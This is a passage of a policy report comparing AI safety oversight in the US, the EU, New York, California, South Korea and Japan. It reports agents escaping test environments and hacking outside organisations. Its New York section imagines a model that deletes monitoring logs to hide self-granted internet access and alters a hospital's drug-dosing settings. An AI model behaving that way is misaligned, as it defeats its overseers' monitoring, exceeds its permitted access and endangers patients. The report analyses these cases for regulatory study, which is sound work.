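The appointment clauses would not have protected Collin Burns, whom the administration dropped after four days. Under Lieu's bill, the NIST director could have replaced his designee, and under the Great American AI Act draft, the commerce secretary could have chosen someone else. The 2024 bill required Senate confirmation, and the hearing would have brought out any objection to Burns's time at Anthropic before he started. But confirmation is slow, so the post might have stayed empty just as long after Chris Fall resigned in July.

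The scientific integrity clause in Lieu's bill might have helped slightly when the White House halted the center's publications. Staff could have reported the order anonymously as a violation, but they would still have had to prove that it broke a policy that the Commerce Department could change. The FRONTIER Act would have helped more, though indirectly, because developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, and larger developers would also have to publish a redacted audit, whether or not the center could publish its own tests. The public would then depend on companies and the auditors they pay, which is worse than having independent tests but better than having no information.

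The clauses that list the center's duties would not have kept the most sensitive cyber testing at Commerce, because a president can give the NSA a similar task without taking anything away from the center. The bills also do not appear to address informal reporting to the White House.

The FRONTIER Act might have affected the June export controls on Anthropic had it been law. It would make emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic could have argued that the controls were in effect such a restriction, and demanded a written finding and a hearing. The government would probably have replied that export controls protect national security more generally, and it's hard to guess which side a court would have taken.

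Lieu's ban on using companies' information could even have backfired in that case. Read literally, the ban would have made it risky for Lutnick to rely on the center's tests of Anthropic's safeguards, because keeping or lifting a control on a company is a way of regulating it.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any of the 2025 and 2026 bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

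The codification bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces of the June package for a floor vote in December and wanted a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Trahan may advance her new version of the act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes as of 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would protect stronger state laws and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

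Trahan could probably get a bill through the House without him. In the Senate she would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming every Democrat voted for it. Some Republican senators may be willing to support a bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Ted Cruz and John Thune were working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a safety bill in September.

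Others want to go much further than the center. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat just elected to the Senate from Michigan, proposes an independent safety agency. According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Mark Warner would keep the work at NIST and have that agency lead a process to test and verify models.

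AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on the core of a final bill. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March, though he acknowledged that their voters could be hard to persuade. AP lists the framework's priorities as protecting children, limiting electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI. A bill limited to these priorities would do nothing for the center.

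## The European AI Office

The European Union already has most of the powers that Congress is debating. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, require changes, take a model off the European market and impose fines. The European AI Office is only a unit inside one of the Commission's departments, but it does most of this work and has legal backing that the UK institute lacks.

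### How a unit came to enforce a law

The European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024 so that officials could start preparing for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which the office enforces. The Act was still awaiting final adoption at the time. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), signed by Thierry Breton as the commissioner responsible, put the office in DG CONNECT, the directorate-general (department) for digital policy. The office has to follow that department's annual management plan.

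The decision made the office responsible for developing tests for general-purpose models, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating possible breaches of the coming law. It also gave the same officials the job of promoting AI, by supporting the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and contributing to Europe's competitiveness.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that member states enforce most rules on AI systems (products such as recruitment tools), while the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, so legally it is hardly a separate body. The law firm Orrick (2024) expected the Commission to delegate its authority over models to the office.

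The office's legal basis is therefore mixed. The Commission could probably move or reorganise the office by another internal decision, much as Burnham moved the British institute. But the powers would stay with the Commission until the European Parliament and the member states' ministers changed the Act, so a commissioner who disliked the office would still need somebody to do its work.

### From a request to a fine

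The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that reach a defined level of capability or that the Commission designates. These developers have to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The table follows the Act's current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

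| Power | When it applies | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | To check compliance, or when the scientific panel shows that it needs the information | Commission | EU courts, if the request is a binding decision |
| Evaluation of a model | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Office, after consulting the member states' AI Board; Commission requests access | EU courts, for binding Commission decisions |
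| Corrective measures | To secure compliance, or when an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk | Commission | EU courts |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | When "necessary and appropriate" | Commission | EU courts |
| Fine | For an intentional or negligent breach, or a refusal to cooperate | Commission, after it hears the developer | Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

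Suppose the office suspects that a developer protects its model badly against theft. It can start with a "structured dialogue", an official conversation in which the company may fix the problem. If that fails, the Commission can request documents, and the request must state a deadline and the possible fines. If the documents don't settle the matter, the office can test the model itself. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it.

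The Commission can then ask the company to change its safeguards. The Act calls this a request too, but a company that ignores it risks a fine. The company can also offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make these binding and then close the case. The Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for measures against a systemic risk, but it doesn't expressly require one before a recall. A court would probably still want good evidence for such a drastic step. A recall would do little about an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

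The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, states that the Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, not only fines.

Legally, "the Commission" means the 27 commissioners, one from each member state, acting together. They can delegate routine decisions to a single commissioner or a senior official, and a request for documents is an obvious candidate. All 27 would almost certainly decide on a large fine against an American company, as they do for fines in major competition cases. The office can therefore test a model on its own authority but needs politicians' agreement to take it off the market.

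### Decisions the office can take itself

Amendments to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, gave the office stronger powers over some AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the office the sole supervisor of systems whose maker also built the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts. The office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

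For these systems the office, rather than the Commission, opens investigations, finds breaches and imposes fines. It can inspect business premises in the EU, question staff and seal records. It can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day the company refuses to cooperate. Here too, the Court of Justice can change any penalty. The office must publish its decisions on breaches, fines and binding commitments, which would make it harder for a commissioner to suppress a finding once the office had adopted it as a decision.

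The split produces strange results. The office could fine OpenAI if ChatGPT broke the rules for AI systems, but only the Commission could fine it if the model inside ChatGPT broke the rules for models. If a German hospital built its own product on the same model, a German authority would normally supervise that product. The inspection power is also weaker than it looks, because the largest developers do most of their research outside the EU.

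At least for now, these powers matter more for consumer products than for the risks the British and American testers study. The same amendments postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, so the office can enforce mainly the Act's bans and transparency rules.

### Staff, money and scientific advice

In May 2024 the Commission said that the office would employ more than 140 people, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists. Only one of its five units was for AI safety, which left far fewer people to test frontier models. The office also has to write guidance, answer companies' questions and run programmes to promote AI, so its total staff is not directly comparable with the British institute's 100-odd technical staff.

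The founding decision did not give the office a protected budget. Its officials had to come from DG CONNECT, and the Commission was to pay for contract staff by moving money from the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme. Operating costs come from the programme's money for AI. This let the office open quickly, but it also means testing competes with other digital projects for money.

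The 2026 amendments require "adequate resources" for the office, and their preamble calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. Legislators probably added this because they too doubted that the office was big enough. But the requirement is subject to the normal budget procedure and contains no number, so it's hard to see how anyone could enforce it.

The European Commission maintains that the office built the structures and skills it needed before its enforcement powers began. That may be true for document requests, which lawyers can largely handle, but it is less convincing for model evaluations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner now responsible, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that models had become harder to assess and that assessing them properly takes talent, expertise and time.

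Outside experts can fill part of the gap. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. The enforcement articles give the adviser no vote or veto, so the adviser's influence depends on whether the officials who draft decisions, and the commissioners who approve them, take the advice.

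The office also has one way to recover money, which is to charge a company that breaks the rules on AI systems for the full cost of investigating it. Fines under the same rules go to the EU's general budget, so the office gains nothing by imposing larger ones.

### Who the office has to work with

Virkkunen is the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy. She has announced the office's main enforcement steps herself, which gives them political weight. But she told TVN24 that the most important thing was to develop European models faster, so that Europe would not depend on Chinese and American ones. Foreign developers could easily suspect that she would therefore be harder on them than on a European company such as Mistral, but so far there is no good evidence that she has been.

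She is fairly sceptical of the developers. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she suggested that industry warnings about human extinction might be partly marketing. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

Inside the Commission, the office works with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency on model testing. It also has to coordinate with the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This coordination matters for ChatGPT, which the Commission considers a large search engine under that law. The preamble to the 2026 amendments lets officials use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies from speculative searches for evidence, but two teams could end up asking OpenAI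 for the same documents.

Member states have less say over models. The AI Board, which has one representative from each state, advises the office and must be consulted before it evaluates a model, but can't veto the evaluation. National authorities can ask the office to act against an AI system under its supervision, and the office has four months to say whether it will and, if not, why. Some governments were slow to meet their own obligations. Marcelin found that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list had national contact points for only eight of the 27 states.

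The scientific panel's 60 experts can send the office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, and the office can respond by evaluating the model. The experts can also ask the Commission to demand information they need. This gives scientists outside the hierarchy a formal way to raise a danger that officials would prefer to leave alone. The safeguard is limited, though, because the Commission selects the experts and the office doesn't have to evaluate the model after an alert.

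### The first requests

The duties on new models began on 2 August 2025, but the office could not enforce them for the first year. During that time, officials held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The Commission still describes these talks as its first choice and its formal powers as a fallback.

During that year the office depended on companies' goodwill for access to models. In spring 2026 OpenAI offered to open its cybersecurity model to the EU. A spokesperson said in iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* that Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission without any discussion of access. The British institute also relied on goodwill, yet it tested Mythos that April. Its experience and relationships with the companies were more useful at that point than a law whose enforcement powers had not yet taken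 effect.

The first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the news was already public on the 26th.) Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety and about 20 got questions on copyright and training data. Other accounts say more than 30 companies got the copyright questions, but that figure may be the total for both groups. Chinese companies were among the recipients.

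As Virkkunen explained in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission included guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation with its requests. It sent no request to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

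The requests were probably binding, though this is slightly unclear. They were titled "Simple request for information", and under the rules for AI systems a company may decline to answer a simple request. The rules for models don't make this distinction. They require the developer to supply the information and allow a fine if it doesn't. According to Euractiv, the Commission in practice sends a second request before it considers a fine. The Commission seems to have chosen the mildest form available for its first attempt.

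### The agents that broke out of their tests

The next requests concerned actual incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. A testing partner had misconfigured the environment, giving Claude a real internet connection instead of a simulated one.

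Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. It sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*.

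Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said that, as of 4 December, the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a formal evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine against either company.

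Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies' best defence is that the Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, and the agents were being tested. The Commission can answer that developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce risks that arise during development. On that view, the companies breached the Act by assessing risks poorly, and the hacking is evidence that they did.

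The Commission's argument seems the stronger one if the model was already on sale in Europe, since its developer then clearly had duties under the Act. It is weaker for a purely internal model. If the companies won on that point, the Act would have a serious gap, because a model can evidently do damage outside the laboratory before anyone sells it. Models on the market before August 2025 also have a transition period, which could complicate the case.

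### Political pressure

The code of practice for general-purpose models was an early opportunity to put pressure on the office. The code describes how developers can meet their duties under the Act. The office organised the drafting, and independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society. The EU published it on 10 July 2025, over two months after the Act's deadline. The US mission to the EU had objected to the draft that spring, and Meta refused to sign the final version. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

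The objections did not stop the code or remove its chapter on safety and security. They may have softened some of the wording, but this is hard to establish from outside because companies were also legitimate participants in the drafting. The code is voluntary, so a developer that finds it too strict can try to show compliance in another way.

The 2026 amendments are a better test of political pressure, because the Commission itself proposed them in November 2025. They delayed the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The Commission said consultations had revealed missing technical standards and delays in naming national authorities. Only eight of the 27 member states had named contact points, which suggests that the delays in naming authorities were real. European companies had also asked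 for a delay, and the amendments' preamble mentions their compliance costs, so business pressure very likely contributed.

The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, and the office's powers over those models began on time. The office also gained new systems to supervise and a legal claim to adequate resources. The push for lighter regulation therefore took away some of the national authorities' immediate work and, if anything, strengthened the office.

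American pressure could have more effect on the case against OpenAI and Anthropic. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expected formal proceedings to increase the tension. Unlike the office's testers, the commissioners who would approve a fine also have to consider trade and defence. The requests to Chinese companies help the Commission argue that it treats everyone alike, but most leading developers are American, so any serious enforcement will mostly affect them.

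As of early December the Commission was still preparing to go ahead, but officials had received the companies' replies less than two weeks earlier and still had a difficult legal question to answer. A delay until January would therefore not be much evidence that Washington had influenced the Commission.

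## New York and California: oversight offices in state departments

New York and California have each passed an AI safety law while Congress debates a federal one. Both laws require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to a state department. Neither state has a power like the European Commission's to test a model and take it off the market. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, unlike SB 53, creates a dedicated office.

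### An AI office in a financial regulator

The office is in New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which licenses and supervises banks and insurers. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026), it reports to the DFS superintendent, whom the governor appoints. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that DFS now also has direct authority over large AI developers outside finance.

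Governor Kathy Hochul named New York's oversight office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The Act requires an office but doesn't mention that name. A later governor could therefore rename DIGIT or merge it with another unit, but couldn't remove the office's duties without the legislature.

In June 2025, the legislature first passed a much tougher bill that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 dropped the ban, cut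 the top fine to $3 million and brought the Act close to California's law.

The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a report with each new model and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the Act defines by the same threshold of deaths, injuries or damage as the federal FRONTIER Act. They must also normally send DIGIT a quarterly summary of their assessments of risks from using models internally. DIGIT must review developers' incident reports, publish a list of registered companies and, from January 2028, report annually to the governor and legislative leaders.

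When Hochul signed the original bill, her office announced that the new office would "assess large frontier developers", according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Under the final text, however, the state assesses only the fee each developer owes. DIGIT has no express power to inspect a company, demand a model, or order a company to stop using one.

### Who can punish a developer

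The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lets DIGIT fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register or for leaving false information in its registration. The company would also owe its unpaid fees. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company classed as large.

The state attorney general can sue for larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) lets her sue when a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework. New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately, so the governor can't order her to drop a case.

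The rule about frameworks is the most important of these and also the easiest to weaken, because each company writes its own framework and can reduce its obligations by promising less. The Act limits this a little by listing ten subjects that a framework must cover and by requiring a company to publish its reasons for any major change within 30 days, but it sets no minimum safety standard for any of those subjects.

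In November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James set up a unit to lead her office's enforcement of the Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit will also give technical help to other investigations, and her office has encouraged AI company employees to come forward with complaints.

### How far the office has got

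In September 2026, DIGIT made its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The announcement, as relayed in WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, named no director above him. According to the announcement, more staff would join within weeks or months, and existing DFS employees had done much of the preparation.

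The state budget includes $10.4 million to carry out the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. That is slightly more than Congress allows the US center for a year, though New York's money must also cover new IT systems. The state had not said how many people the office would eventually employ.

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that registration opened on 10 November and that large developers have until 1 January to complete it. A company must give its addresses, its main owners and three people who can answer the state's questions, and must renew the statement at least every two years. DFS has also issued guidance that sets quarterly deadlines for summaries of internal risks, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

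### What a financial regulator knows how to do

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervises banks more or less continuously. Banks send regular filings, and examiners visit to inspect their records and question their staff. DFS can then tell the managers what to fix, and a bank that refuses could eventually lose its license. Banks and insurers pay for this supervision through fees.

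Under the RAISE Act, large developers will submit filings and pay fees that cover the cost of running the system. If ten companies registered and split $10.4 million equally, each would pay just over $1 million, although the Act doesn't specify how DFS should calculate the shares. The fees should give DIGIT some protection from budget cuts, because cutting its spending would save taxpayers very little.

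DFS also has experience making executives personally answer for a company's security. The New York Department of Financial Services (2016) proposed cybersecurity rules that would make senior managers responsible for the company's cybersecurity program and require them to file an annual certification of compliance. A regulator can fairly easily build a case on a false certificate. In 2022 DFS fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million, partly because it had certified compliance with rules it was breaking.

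DIGIT could try something similar with AI developers, since the New York State Senate's *§ 1429. Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets it consider additional reporting requirements. An annual certificate, signed by an executive, that the company has followed its framework would plausibly count as one. Examinations would be much harder to introduce this way, because a court might well find that the power to write reporting rules doesn't include the power to send inspectors into a laboratory. DIGIT also lacks the threat of taking away a license, which makes bank examiners so persuasive, because developers register with the state but don't need a license from it.

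The gap in technical expertise is larger. DFS has staff who know cybersecurity and technology regulation, and Gilman was previously general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, a compliance software company. People with these backgrounds can spot a missing commitment in a safety framework, but they are less likely to know whether a company's test for dangerous biological knowledge is any good. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but AI models have no comparable number.

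New York hopes to fill the gap with a new research center at Binghamton University. The center will bring together 80 experts and use the computers of Empire AI, a university consortium partly funded by the state, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026). The center's interim directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia University. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the center will independently evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks.

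That is a lot of expertise for a state to call on, but most of the 80 presumably have other jobs. The Act also doesn't give the center or DIGIT a right to see unreleased models. The center can test whatever the public can buy but needs a company's permission to test anything else, much like the British institute.

### One incident in two states

Suppose a large developer with offices in both states uses its newest model to maintain its own and some customers' software. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers find that the model has deleted log entries showing that it gave itself wider internet access. The engineers rely on those logs to monitor the model, and nobody had set up a test to provoke this behavior. At noon on Wednesday, they discover that the model also changed the settings of a hospital's drug-dosing system, a change that could kill a patient at any moment.

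Both laws count a model's deception of its developer as a "critical safety incident" if the model uses it to subvert monitoring and the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company's lawyers could dispute whether the last condition was met. In New York, the company can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion, because the reporting period also starts once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The table assumes that Monday's discovery was enough.

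| Date in 2027 | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 9 a.m. | 72-hour period begins | 15-day period begins |
| Wednesday 3 March, noon | 24-hour period for an emergency warning begins | The same |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Report due at DIGIT | No report due yet |
| Thursday 4 March, noon | Warning due to police or another suitable authority | The same |
| Tuesday 16 March | Company may already have amended its report | Report due at the Office of Emergency Services |

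The emergency warning matters most for the patients, and it doesn't have to go to either AI office. The police or a health agency could contact the hospital, which could disconnect the system. Infobae reported that, according to DIGIT's website, the warning does not replace the 72-hour report.

On Thursday morning, Gilman's team would have a report with the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The team has to review the report and can telephone the company's registered contacts. It can pass the report to other government bodies, such as the US center or the Californian authorities, and must consider sending it to James's office. It can't order the company to switch the model off, and DIGIT has little to threaten the company with if it refuses to answer questions.

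A report written after three days may also lack detail. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) allows the company to add to it later but doesn't require it to. DIGIT could fix this with a rule, because its rulemaking power specifically covers information from after an incident. California's longer deadline should produce a fuller first report, but in this example the state would get it almost two weeks after the danger to patients began.

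James could sue if the company reported late, lied or broke its own framework. If it had done everything it promised and reported on time, she would have no case under the RAISE Act, however badly the model behaved. She might not hear about the incident from DIGIT, because DIGIT decides whether to refer it and answers to an official the governor appoints. An employee could still go to her directly.

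New York's public-records law doesn't cover these reports, and DIGIT's annual report will contain only anonymous, combined information about incidents. This should make companies more candid, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether DIGIT handled a case well.

Many incidents would probably fall outside both laws. A loss of control or a theft of model weights counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was physically injured and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The incident might have qualified only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get round its controls. Companies worried about missing a deadline would be safer reporting doubtful cases, but neither law requires them to.

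### California's emergency office and its auditors

The two laws are otherwise very similar in substance. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, they require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a company can mostly write one set of documents for both states.

In California, an existing agency rather than a new AI regulator receives the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks. This agency, the Office of Emergency Services, coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. It can forward a report to the governor, the legislature or another agency. The office is suited to handling an incident that has already become a disaster, such as a chemical release, because it knows which agencies to mobilize. It is less suited to studying a model's deleted logs, although it includes a cybersecurity center.

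California's attorney general, who is elected like New York's, enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious risks, which could matter a good deal when a company decides that an incident doesn't need to be reported. But it has no registration fee. It also gives no one a general power to add reporting duties, so California would usually need new legislation to fix a gap that DIGIT could fix with a rule.

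California's 2026 measures focus on private auditors, whom SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire. AB 1405 centers on a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 on state-approved private organizations that verify developers' safety practices. A register helps the public identify auditors and complain about bad ones, but it doesn't establish that a registered auditor can test a frontier model. State approval could establish this only if the officials who grant it understand the auditors' methods, so California would need some of the same specialists New York is looking for. An Illinois law that requires independent audits from 2027 should increase demand for auditors regardless of what California does.

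### What Washington could take away

Federal preemption threatens both systems. Days before Hochul signed the original bill, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, as the National Law Review noted. An executive order can't repeal a state law, though the Justice Department can ask a court to strike one down. Congress has much more power to override state laws. If it passed the FRONTIER Act's original limits on state rules, and courts applied them to existing laws, DIGIT would still legally exist but have hardly anything to enforce.

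The RAISE Act also lets DIGIT accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, provided the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this route must send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the report to federal authorities.

Under the Act, the federal standard can be a guidance document rather than a law. The Super Intelligence Force's planned reporting system might therefore qualify if its written standards were strict enough, even if reporting to Washington remained voluntary. Once a developer told DIGIT it would follow such guidance, not following it would violate New York law.

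## South Korea, Japan and Australia: three ways to set up a national institute

South Korea, like New York, has written its AI safety office into a statute. Japan shares its institute among a dozen ministries and agencies, and Australia made its institute a branch of the industry department. All three seem much smaller than the British institute, and none can fine a company or force it to hand over a model.

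### South Korea: named in law, run by a ministry

The South Korean institute opened in November 2024, before it had a basis in law. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills and provided for an AI Safety Institute, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials described its safety duties for frontier models as a world first, Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, but the EU's duties had applied to new models since August 2025.

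Article 12 of the Act covers the institute. In the contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), it comes straight after articles on a presidential AI council and an AI policy center, and long before those on developers' safety duties, investigations and fines. The Minister of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) is responsible for both enforcing the Act and operating the institute, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

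The ministry has kept the main decisions for itself. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold New York also uses, has to manage the model's risks throughout its life and send the results to the ministry. Under the draft decree described in Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the minister also decides whether a system is "high-impact", meaning that it could endanger lives or fundamental rights in a field such as healthcare or energy. The ministry can inspect companies, order them to correct problems and fine those that refuse. But Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the ministry has promised a one-year grace period before any fines, so companies can expect none before January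 2027.

Ministry officials will probably need the institute's experts to judge what developers submit, which would give the institute some influence over enforcement. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, urged the National Assembly to give the institute a firmer role by amending Article 12 so that it could test systems already in use and publish its findings. Publication would let outsiders see when the ministry had ignored a bad result.

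South Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public research body. ETRI's website lists it alongside laboratories for computing and satellite communications. A tester with a concern therefore has to go through ETRI and then the ministry to reach the president, who chairs the national AI council.

The first director, Kim Myung-joo, was a professor of information security. His three-year term runs until November 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*. The fixed term should make him harder to remove quietly than the directors of the US center, one of whom lasted four days, though it doesn't make him independent. At the launch he stressed that the institute was "not a regulatory agency" and would not hold back AI companies' expansion abroad. One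 of its three founding goals is to help Korean AI companies make their products safe.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute started with eight people on loan from the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) and planned to grow to about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The newspaper linked the early staff shortage to the institute's position inside ETRI.

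It's hard to name a government decision that the institute's work has changed. Its activities in 2026 include a Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by independent experts. Kim announced the edition at an event described by KDI, a Korean policy research institute. It may inform officials without changing any decision. The ministry could also be taking the institute's advice on the Act in private.

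### Japan: one institute, twelve ministries

Japan launched its institute on 14 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. The government put it in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*. IPA is a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. It supplies the institute's secretariat, but neither METI nor the Digital Agency controls the institute alone.

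Twelve ministries and agencies, including those for defense, health and the police, take part in the institute, along with five public bodies that mostly do research, according to a July briefing by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). A council led by the Cabinet Office gives the institute its policy directions and receives its plans and results. Below the council, a steering committee chaired by the institute's executive director considers individual projects. The committee was originally planned to meet monthly, according to an earlier briefing by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2024).

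The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive vice president and chief data officer at the insurance group Sompo Holdings. An insurer doesn't build frontier models, so her conflict of interest is probably smaller than it would be if she worked for a developer. But she has less time for the institute than a full-time director would, and the council structure gives her many people to consult.

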